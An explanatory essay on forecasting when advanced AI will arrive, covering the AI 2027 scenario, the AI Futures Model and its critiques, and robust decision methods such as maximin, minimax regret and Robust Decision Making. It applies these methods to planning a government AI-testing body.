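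The title of AI 2027 has caused a lot of confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Their median dates were later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the full automation of coding gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, an even chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

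### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is a set of equations for the same process. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A method that achieves the same ability with half the computing power therefore counts as much as doubling the chips.

A user supplies projections of the leading company's computing power and staff, and estimates of how much AI systems already help and how quickly they are improving at research. Only some of these numbers are based on data. The authors call the others intuitive guesses, and their website lets anyone change them.

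From there the model runs in a loop. More effective compute produces more capable AI systems, which write more of the code for experiments and have better research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions and learn more from each experiment. The company then finds software improvements sooner, which raises effective compute again.

Several things slow the loop down. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments also need computing power, which adding more AI coders doesn't provide. In August 2026 the authors added another delay, the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better method.

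The main outputs are dates for a series of milestones. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher could do all of the company's AI research without people. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model requires an estimate of how capable such a system would be. The 2025 version used a METR time horizon for this. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential, his predicted date moved five years later, to 2034. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They prefer coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's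 software engineers.

They also give a simplified version of the uplift method that anyone can work through by hand. If U is the uplift today, U* the uplift from an Automated Coder and T the doubling time of U − 1, the wait is

T × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

They subtract 1 from the uplift because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that an Automated Coder would raise this to 20 times, and that the doubling time was 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028.

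However, nobody knows today's uplift very well. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4, which is probably an overestimate. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030. That is a wide range for a single input. A better study could narrow it, but it is less clear that a study could do the same for a question like "which time horizon would replace a programmer?"

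After the Automated Coder, the important question is whether the loop runs away. Suppose the first doubling in the speed of research takes a time T, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b).

With T = 6 months and b = 0.7, five doublings take about 17 months, and even an unlimited number would take only 20. With b = 1.2, the first five take about 45 months, and each one after that takes longer still. The model behind *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7. In the December 2025 version, the median was 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste, but b was below 1 in 38% of the runs. The estimate of b is based partly on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other skills, which is fairly indirect evidence for a number that matters so much.

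Each author runs the model many times with values drawn from his own ranges, and then adjusts the result. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet and for a possible shortage of training data.

### Working through the interactions

A trend line describes one quantity, but a plan often fails because of how several quantities interact. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that writing out a whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. CFG's nine questions contain a good example of such a connection. A government might hope that its leading developer will build a large lead and use the spare time to make its systems safe. The same government might also favour letting anyone download powerful models, to help its smaller companies. But rivals could build on those models,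 which would shrink the lead that the safety work depends on.

The interactions that scenarios are supposed to reveal are mostly political, but AI scenarios seem to have been least accurate about politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) concludes that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. A scenario may still be a good way to find a conflict between two policies, but its account of how governments will resolve that conflict deserves less trust.

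Nardo could reach that verdict only because the 2021 scenario made definite claims. A prediction of "major disruption in the coming years" can never be clearly wrong. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers throughout, and its authors invited critics to publish their own scenarios so that people could later judge who was right. In August 2026 they estimated that AI had progressed at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

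### Testing a policy inside a scenario

Vague policies are hard to fault because it is unclear when they apply or who has to do what. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) call for stress-testing AI policy proposals by placing each one in a detailed scenario and working out how each party would respond.

A law might require public testers to examine every powerful AI system before its release. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind it. The company could lose its whole lead during a three-month examination, so its managers have a strong reason to postpone the release and use the system internally, where the law doesn't apply. By the time the testers see the system, the company may have used it to build the next one.

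The planner now has specific problems to fix, which they could have missed even after a long discussion of "testing before release". The duty to test could depend on what a system can do, whether or not the company plans to release it. Someone needs the power to stop its internal use if the testers find a problem. The testers may need security clearances, which take months to get, so hiring has to start well before the scenario's dangerous period.

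The writer of a scenario controls every character and can make almost any policy succeed or fail, so it helps if the people who propose a policy don't also write the story that tests it. A policy tuned to one story may also do badly in another. In the slow, unregulated future in the table, for example, few systems would reach the new capability threshold, and the testers would have no legal reason to look at the ordinary products that hospitals were buying. This is a reason to run the same policy through several scenarios, as CFG's set allows.

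The AI Futures Project has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which countries agree to slow AI development. A causal model can also help with this kind of test. The August 2026 version simulates the training of the leading company's models, so it can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay each milestone, whereas a written scenario can only include the delay as an assumption.

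### The odds against any exact path

The most common objection to a scenario forecast is that the scenario won't happen. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus sees only a very small chance that events will go exactly as *AI 2027* describes.

The arithmetic supports him. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, even if it makes it more convincing. Probabilities multiply along a story as they did for the five budget questions, so ten steps that are each 80% likely given all the earlier ones have a combined chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% a step, the combined chance is still only 35%, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

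One possible reply is that the steps tend to happen together, which works if the 80% describes each step taken alone. If each later step becomes 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. Some steps in AI scenarios are plausibly linked in this way. Secrecy, theft and rivalry between governments would all become more likely if AI systems automated AI research. But however closely the steps are linked, the whole story can't be more probable than its least probable step, and some of the political steps in *AI 2027* look much less than 80% likely.

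A detailed scenario can be useful to a planner even though its exact path is improbable. *AI 2027* itself calls its path one of many possible futures, and a plan can fail in many of them for the same reason. A law on testing before release, for example, would fail in any future where developers keep their best systems in-house, regardless of which companies do so or when. The planner needs the probability of that whole group of futures, which may be large even if each one is very unlikely.

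This defence works for someone testing a plan, but not for the many readers who took the story's dates as a forecast. Experiments have also tested whether vivid detail makes people overestimate how likely a story is.

### The dispute over the timelines model

*AI 2027* also drew a more technical criticism. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym reviewed the code and write-up of its timelines model, which forecast when AI would outdo the best human programmers. The critic found that the model's structure was weak and that it had been checked very little against past data.

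The worst trouble was with the shape of the curve. The two forecasters each gave about 40% weight to a version in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never exceeds 45 however large n becomes. The horizon therefore reaches infinity in under four years, from any starting point. This made other inputs matter far less than they should have. One forecaster thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six weeks, and the other said ten years. Starting from 15 minutes and counting 2,000 hours to a working year, the curve reaches six weeks after about 29 months and ten years only 8 months later. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the full model still gave a median date of 2035.

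The critic also ran the model backwards. Its formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated AI's contribution over roughly that period at 3 to 30%. For their preferred version, the authors had fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. A graph that members of the group had shared as the scenario's prediction had not come from the model.

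The underlying problem was a shortage of data. METR's series had 11 points at the time, and the model had roughly nine or more parameters. The critic fitted two simple accelerating curves to the same points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon, while the other had reached a time horizon of a few months.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections, but denied that these overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median significantly. He defended the model's complexity by saying that forecasters should make their best guess about each relevant factor. He and Kokotajlo also challenged others to build something better. The critic had declined to offer an alternative,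 and advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty.

The challenge is fair to anyone who needs a date, because a forecaster who refuses to model AI's effect on research has in practice assumed that it is zero or already in the trend. But the critic was right about the model, as its developers' own revisions show. They first gave the 10% figure a range, in an update that made Lifland's forecast about two years later. In December 2025 they replaced the model, and the date for a superhuman coder, with every input at its median, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

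About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI systems would help before that milestone. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from AI. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing needs of experiments added roughly a year each. The authors acknowledged that changes to the model had moved their views more than new evidence about AI had. The five-year correction is longer than the entire period covered by a testing budget that runs to 2030.

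Even a causal model with a sound structure can produce a poor forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's premises have held up impressively, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

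### A miss in the other direction

The rebuilt AI Futures Model soon erred in the opposite direction, forecasting progress that was too slow. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, as reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, later calculated from METR's report from inside Anthropic that AI help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the author with the most aggressive settings had got a speedup that large by November in fewer than 4% of his model runs.

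The forecasters dealt with this by discarding the runs that didn't match. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. They all now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

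Filtering runs is a reasonable way to bring new evidence into a simulation. But the surviving runs come from the same equations that had made the evidence look so unlikely, and the authors had only tentative ideas about what was wrong with those equations. Their simpler methods, most of which just extend a recent trend, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which is somewhat reassuring. However, much of the data for those methods also came from Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

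Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a different step in the model. METR measured progress in AI research, which is evidence about when AI might automate that research. The model treats the step from there to expert ability in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect this step to take much longer usually say that AI systems would need data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect, and METR's report provides no evidence about that. Tadepalli isn't sure that they are right, but the objection shows how a causal model helps people find the exact step they disagree about.

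The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the authors have moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a good plan needs no more time than that and has a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

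## The case for strategies that do not rest on one forecast

A plan with a fallback, like the one Mowshowitz recommends, can succeed whether the crucial events come in 2027 or much later, so the planner can decide what to do without first settling which date is right. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) builds a method on this idea. It advises analysts to ask which of today's options would turn out reasonably well across many different futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

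One of their illustrations comes from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Some of the essays were broadly right, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones. A planner who picks the most convincing forecast of AI and works out the best plan for it takes much the same gamble as a reader who trusted a single essay.

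The RAND group still wants analysts to look for the optimal plan whenever the risks are well defined, as they are for a motor insurer, according to *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of the group's method by Mogensen and Thorstad (2022). Lempert and colleagues also accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who will risk almost anything to get rich may care only about the few futures with enormous gains. A government that tests AI systems probably has more to lose from a bad failure than to gain from a spectacular success, so it is closer to the kind of decision-maker Lempert and colleagues had in mind.

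Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

### Three rules that need no probabilities

Suppose the government is choosing between three plans for its testing body. It can wait and spend almost nothing for now, build capacity by hiring a small permanent staff that can grow, or bet on fast progress and hire staff now to test very powerful systems. The table gives invented figures for each plan's net benefit if AI progress is slow, on trend or fast.

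| Plan | Slow | On trend | Fast | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −10 | −10 | 18 |
| Build capacity | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bet on fast | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, the simplest rule, the planner picks the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoff is −10 for waiting, 0 for the bet and 2 for building capacity, so the planner builds capacity.

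Minimax regret uses the gap between what a plan yields in a future and what the best available plan would have yielded there. If u(i, j) is the payoff of plan i in future j, and k runs through all the plans, the regret is

R(i, j) = maxₖ u(k, j) − u(i, j).

If progress is fast, the best plan yields 8, so a government that waited has a regret of 8 − (−10) = 18. The planner finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan where that number is smallest. This is again the plan to build capacity, with a largest regret of 6.

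The remaining rule is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for seeking a good enough option instead of the best one. Here the planner might demand a payoff of at least 2 in every future, which only the option of building capacity provides.

All three rules lead to the same plan, although it is the best plan in only one of the three futures. They won't always do so, and each has an obvious weakness. A planner using maximin considers only each plan's worst case, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) call a central objection to the rule. Even if building capacity yielded only 2 in all three futures, the planner would still choose it over the bet, which yields 5 or 8 in two of them. The results of using a floor depend heavily on where the planner sets it. At 3, no plan passes, and at 0, the bet passes too.

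The statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret as a practical rule of thumb for people who have only a vague idea of the probabilities, as long as at least one plan had a largest possible loss that everyone could accept. He also listed problems with the rule, which Lempert and colleagues repeat. In a group, a view that one member holds can count as much as a view that a hundred share. Members can also steer the result by lying about how much weight they give to each future.

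### The price of robustness

Now suppose the planner does have probabilities, and puts the chance of slow progress at 10%, on-trend progress at 20% and fast progress at 70%. The expected value of each plan is its average payoff, weighted by these probabilities:

Wait: 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × (−10) = −5.2

Build capacity: 0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.3

Bet on fast: 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.6

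The bet is now clearly the best plan. A government that builds capacity anyway gives up 3.3 on average, half of what the bet would have yielded, in exchange for robustness.

Building capacity gives up that much only if the probabilities are right. If the chances were instead 50%, 30% and 20%, building capacity would be worth 5.7 and the bet 3.1, so the government would lose 2.6 by trusting the wrong forecast.

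The planner can also turn the calculation round and ask how likely fast progress must be before the bet is worth making. If s is the probability of slow progress and f the probability of fast progress, the bet has the higher expected value than building capacity when

f > (1 + 6s)/7.

If the chance of slow progress is 10%, the bet is the better choice whenever f, the chance of fast progress, exceeds about 23%. On these figures, two officials who put f at 40% and 70% should both prefer the bet, so they do not need to settle their disagreement. An official who still wants to build capacity needs a better reason than uncertainty about the exact probability.

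### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, which is that adding a plan to the list can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan that yields −20 if progress is slow or on trend and 20 if it is fast. The best payoff in the fast future rises from 8 to 20, so every other plan's regret there grows by 12. The largest regrets are now 30 for waiting, 18 for building capacity, 12 for the bet and 30 for the reckless plan, so minimax regret selects the bet.

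The planner therefore switches from building capacity to the bet, although neither plan has changed and the reckless plan itself loses. It loses under maximin and the floor as well, but those rules still favour building capacity. (At 10%, 20% and 70%, the reckless plan has an expected value of 8, the highest of the four, so a planner who trusted those probabilities would choose it.)

This breaks a principle that decision theorists call Chernoff's condition. The University of Washington's *Decision Theory* course explains it with a diner who picks chocolate cake from a menu of chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream. The diner then hears that the ice cream has run out and switches to lemon cake. Most people would find that irrational, since the diner hadn't wanted ice cream anyway.

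The flaw matters in practice because someone has to write the list of plans, and an official who favoured the bet could get it chosen by adding a reckless plan to the list. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a strong reason to prefer a fixed floor, which a plan passes or fails regardless of what else is on the list. They add that regret is a poor guide to catastrophes, because if every plan ended in the same disaster, all of them would have zero regret.

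Lempert and colleagues prefer to judge plans by regret because leaders want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. That concern matters to a government, but it seems less important than avoiding disaster. A planner can first reject plans whose outcomes could fall below an acceptable minimum, then use regret to choose among the rest.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Anyone can work through three plans and three futures by hand. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to test plans against hundreds or even millions of futures.

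It starts with the people who have a stake in the decision. They work with the analysts to list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success they will use, and the relationships among these. For the testing body, the actions might include hiring and contracts, and the uncertainties might include the pace of progress and whether the law gives testers access. One measure of success could be the share of powerful systems the body tests before anyone uses them.

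The analysts put the relationships into a computer model and run each plan through a large set of futures. Each run shows what would follow if one set of assumptions were true, and the analysts don't claim that the model predicts anything. Leaving out a future that matters is worse here than including a few impossible ones, because the analysts can inspect a suspicious future later and throw it out.

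The analysts next look for the conditions under which each plan fails. Officials can do little with a long list of failures, so the analysts use a statistical search called scenario discovery to look for a short description that fits most of them. Suppose a plan fails in 60 of 200 futures. If 50 futures fit the description "fast progress and no legal access", and the plan fails in 40 of those, the description covers two-thirds of the failures and is right 80% of the time. Adding conditions would usually make the description right more often but cover fewer failures.

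The analysts start from a plan and find the futures in which it would fail. The result is a kind of scenario, though the scenario planners at Shell or CFG work in the opposite order, from futures to plans.

The analysts then show what the stakeholders would gain and lose by switching plans. They can reintroduce probabilities at this final stage. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of the two across 1,611 futures. The researchers mapped which policy was better at each probability of severe climate damage, rather than assuming a single probability. The mixture beat the tax alone when both severe damage and certain departures from textbook economics were at least moderately likely.

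Finally, the stakeholders use what they have learned to design better plans, and the process repeats. The analysts also use the computer to search for new futures that would overturn the conclusion. If they find none, the case for the plan is stronger, but it still depends on the quality of the model that generated the futures.

### A water agency revises its plan

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan to meet growing demand, mainly by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

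The analysts tested the plan against 200 futures to 2030, which differed in climate, the agency's success in carrying out its plan, the cost of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. The agency counted the plan as failing if supplying water and covering shortages cost at least 20% more than its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

The plan failed, with high costs, when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. If only one or two of these things happened, the plan did reasonably well. Knowing this was much more useful to the agency than knowing only the number of failures, because it could watch for that combination.

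The analysts then compared the 2005 plan with six alternatives. Some were fixed schedules. Others were adaptive plans, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. Keeping the 2005 plan's early actions but adding these reviews cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30. Making all the proposed improvements at once would have removed almost all the high-cost futures, but would have been harder.

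The agency chose an option in between. It made the plan adaptive and, early on, expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years. That left 25 high-cost futures.

Most of the improvement came from a promise to review the plan and respond, which is easy to make. But the managers in the model always notice the gap and act on it, while real managers may face a budget cut or an election in the year they are supposed to build something. The analysts also lacked good cost data for the alternatives and ranked them by difficulty instead, so the agency could see how many failures each improvement would prevent but not whether it was worth the money.

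### Assumptions, signposts and pathways

A planner without a computer model can still make a plan more robust. Assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers developed and the US Army has used, starts from an existing plan. The planner looks for the plan's load-bearing assumptions, those that would make it fail if they proved false, and asks which of them could prove false while the plan is in force.

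For the testing body, one such assumption is that developers will let public testers examine their strongest systems. The planner can respond with what Lempert and colleagues call shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts. A shaping action, such as a law that guarantees access, makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action, such as developing tests that work on whatever developers release to the public, limits the damage if the assumption fails. A signpost, perhaps a growing delay between a developer's first internal use of a system and its release, is a sign that the assumption may be failing.

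Adaptive pathways, a method that Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, extends this to a sequence of actions. The planner assumes every action will work only up to some point, estimates where that point is, and maps which other actions could replace it. Some early choices rule out later ones. For instance, a testing body that spends its whole budget on a ten-year lease for computers may be unable to switch to a method that needs more people. The map helps the planner find a first step that keeps good options open.

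The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the testing body pays people to do tasks against the clock, as METR does, and this becomes impractical once the longest time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work. If a replacement takes a year to prepare, the switch has to start a year before that. With a doubling time of T days, the trigger is

160 × 2^(−365/T) hours.

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give triggers of about 44, 23 and 9 hours, so an adaptive plan still needs a projection, but only for one year ahead, the time needed to prepare the replacement. The triggers differ by a factor of five, compared with a factor of two thousand for the projections to 2030.

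The planner also needs to know when the trend has reached the trigger. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, included all three triggers, so that one measurement could not show whether any of them had been reached. When measurements are this uncertain, the planner has to decide in advance whether starting too early or too late would be worse. The lower triggers seem more sensible here because a false alarm would waste some preparation, while a late start could leave the body unable to test the most powerful systems.

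### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, mainly the work of the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a standard of rational choice for cases where maximising expected value could be self-deceptive. The decision-maker first says what would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

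In its usual form, the planner starts from a best estimate and lets the possible error α grow. The robustness of plan q is the largest error at which even the worst result is still acceptable:

α̂(q) = max {α : the lowest payoff of q, for any error up to α, is at least r}.

Here r is the payoff that the planner requires. Suppose the testing body expects to face 40 powerful systems in 2030 and wants to test at least 80% of them. A staff that can test 50 systems a year would meet this target for up to 62.5 systems, so the plan still works if the true number is up to about 56% above the estimate. With a staff that can test 70 a year, the plan works up to 119% above the estimate. If the body must test every system, these margins drop to 25% and 75%, because a stricter target leaves less room for error in the estimate.

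Info-gap theory is easy to explain to a minister and needs no probabilities. But it doesn't show how likely an error of 56% is, and it starts from the estimate of 40. If the true number could just as well be 400, it hardly matters which staff tolerates a slightly bigger error. The theory probably offers little help with something like the length of tasks AI can do in 2030, where reasonable projections are thousands of times apart.

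### The choice of futures

One objection to all of these methods is that the result depends on which futures the planner includes. In the payoff table, if the planner leaves out slow progress, both maximin and minimax regret favour the bet. If the planner leaves out fast progress instead, minimax regret favours waiting, with a largest regret of 2 against 3 for building capacity. So someone who controls the list of futures can get any of the three plans chosen.

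In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), Quinn and colleagues examined the water supply of the Upper Colorado River basin within the state of Colorado. They generated futures from the historical record, from climate change projections and from reconstructions of the distant past, and also from a broad sample that spanned all of these. The ranking of water users by robustness changed with the set of futures, and so did the factors that seemed to matter most. This is a problem for adaptive plans because planners use those factors to decide what to monitor.

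*Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a study of a reservoir in Tanzania, found that the most robust designs differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used. The ranking of plans can also depend on how robustness is measured. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions under which different measures agree or disagree on that ranking, and tests them on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

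The usual reply from the RAND group is to include as many different futures as possible. This works well for finding out how a plan could fail, since an extra future can only reveal another weakness. It works less well for choosing between plans, because under maximin one absurdly bad future can determine the choice, and a planner who counts failures can change the count by adding more futures of one kind. RDM is therefore more trustworthy for finding the conditions that break a plan than for ranking plans by how often they fail. A planner who wants a ranking should repeat it with a different set of futures, as Quinn and colleagues did.

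### Hidden probabilities

A related objection is that choosing which futures to test involves assumptions about probability. An agency that prefers a strategy that fails in 25 of 200 futures to one that fails in 30 is treating the futures as equally likely. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), a commentary on Quinn and colleagues' study, acknowledges that analysts usually assume this at first and judge the likelihood of the futures later, with stakeholders. Analysts also make assumptions about how far each factor can vary and whether the factors move independently. If they treat low rainfall and low imports as unrelated when the same drought would cause both, they will test too few futures in which both occur.

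Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to Martin Starr's domain criterion, which influenced RDM. Under this criterion, the planner considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures and picks the plan that has the highest expected value in the largest share of these assignments. For the three original plans in the table, building capacity comes first in about 48% of the assignments, the bet in 40% and waiting in 12%. But to calculate these shares, the planner has to weight every assignment equally. Averaging over all of them gives each future a probability of exactly one-third, which is the kind of definite probability the planner was trying to avoid.

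To avoid this problem, Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that if the evidence doesn't support any single assignment as the correct one, the weights only measure how widely the assignments agree and aren't probabilities. They aren't sure how persuasive this argument is. It also doesn't help with a count of futures, because exactly one future will happen.

The objection is right about counting, but it has less force against maximin, minimax regret or a floor that a plan must meet in every future, because these rules don't weight the futures. The planner still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. That is easier than deciding whether fast progress has a 20% or a 70% chance, and people who disagree about the figure may agree that fast progress should be included.

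### What a Bayesian can already do

The last objection comes from Bayesians, who assign a probability to every future, revise it as evidence arrives and maximise expected value. They can say that they don't need a new method in order to appreciate flexibility. Suppose a fourth plan lets the testing body delay its main decision until the pace of progress is clear, and then do whatever suits that pace, at a cost of 1. It yields 9, 5 and 7 in the three futures. With probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, its expected value is

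0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.8,

slightly more than the 6.6 from betting on fast progress. The Bayesian would choose it, and would pay up to 1.2 for the chance to decide later. Maximin, minimax regret and the floor all favour this plan too. A Bayesian can also allow for the horror of a catastrophe by giving it a very low payoff. Much of the appeal of robust plans therefore has nothing to do with rejecting probabilities.

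A Bayesian still needs to get the probabilities from somewhere. The philosopher John Broome, whose view Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle them, but thinks policymakers should make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. However, a plan that looks best on that guess may look terrible on another guess that fits the evidence equally well.

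Broome's advice is reasonable for a person deciding alone, especially one who tries several guesses and checks whether the answer changes. But a government's ministers, experts and voters will make different guesses, and expected value alone gives no way to choose among them. RDM is useful here because the participants can look for a plan that most of them accept for their own reasons. Lempert and colleagues report that the Californian agency won support for its plan even from people who doubted climate change.

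### Evidence that the methods improve outcomes

There is very little direct evidence that decisions made this way turn out better. The method's developers wrote in 2006 that the claim would ultimately need empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad found that the existing evaluations look at how people use the tools and what they think of them, but don't track the long-run results of the decisions. This is understandable, since those results can take decades to appear. Supporters can cite evidence that traditional methods do badly under deep uncertainty, but that doesn't show that this method does better than other alternatives.

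The fall from 120 high-cost futures to 25 is a model result, so it doesn't fill the gap. If the model misrepresents the aquifers or the managers, the real improvement could be much smaller.

The evidence that the methods can expose a bad assumption is somewhat better. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

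Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay such owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the law would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed the law. RAND considers its analysis a significant contribution to the debate, but nobody can tell whether the vote would have gone differently without it. An ordinary sensitivity test of the compensation assumption would also have revealed the problem, so the case is better evidence for varying assumptions than for the full RDM procedure.

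Researchers could get more direct evidence from hindcasts without waiting several decades. They could give two teams only the information a water agency had in 2005, ask one for the best plan based on a single forecast and the other for a robust plan, and compare what each plan would have cost in the droughts and wet years that followed.

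## Whether elaborate forecasts predict better outside AI

Researchers have tested forecasting methods against each other since the 1970s, on subjects including grocery sales, elections and the cost of solar power. The results are the best available evidence on whether the detail in a causal model or a scenario makes it more accurate than a trend line.

### The Makridakis competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested simple methods against the Box-Jenkins method, the most popular approach among statisticians at the time. Box-Jenkins fits an equation in which each value of a series depends on earlier values and earlier errors. A forecast of no change, adjusted for the season, turned out to be 1.4% more accurate, according to Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*. Simple exponential smoothing was 2.6% more accurate. It forecasts the next value with a running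 average,

ℓ(t) = α y(t) + (1 − α) ℓ(t−1),

where y(t) is the latest value and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and so on back through the series.

Statisticians replied that such results were impossible, and their criticism led to a series of open competitions, according to MOFC's *M1 competition*. The first, M1, compared 21 methods on up to 1,001 economic series in 1982, and the simple methods did well again. They also did well in M3, in 2000, where a simple method performed best, beating exponential smoothing by 1.3%.

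These early rounds are weaker evidence against causal models than they may seem. As Makridakis (1983) acknowledged in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, M1 included only extrapolation methods because the organisers had no data on causes. It showed that sophisticated extrapolation was no better than simple extrapolation, but did not test whether knowing the causes would have helped.

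In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) attribute the poor results of sophisticated methods to two mistaken assumptions by their designers. The first is that the model that best fits past data will also forecast best. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits random variation in the past data as well as the pattern. The second is that the pattern will stay the same. When it changes, a simple method usually relies on fewer assumptions that can fail.

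Complex methods first won clearly in the M4 competition in 2018. The organisers supplied 100,000 series from six fields, recorded at intervals from an hour to a year. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and his error was 9.4% lower than that of a benchmark averaging simple smoothing methods. But INSEAD Knowledge reported that pure machine learning did worse than standard statistical methods. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' main paper, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods.

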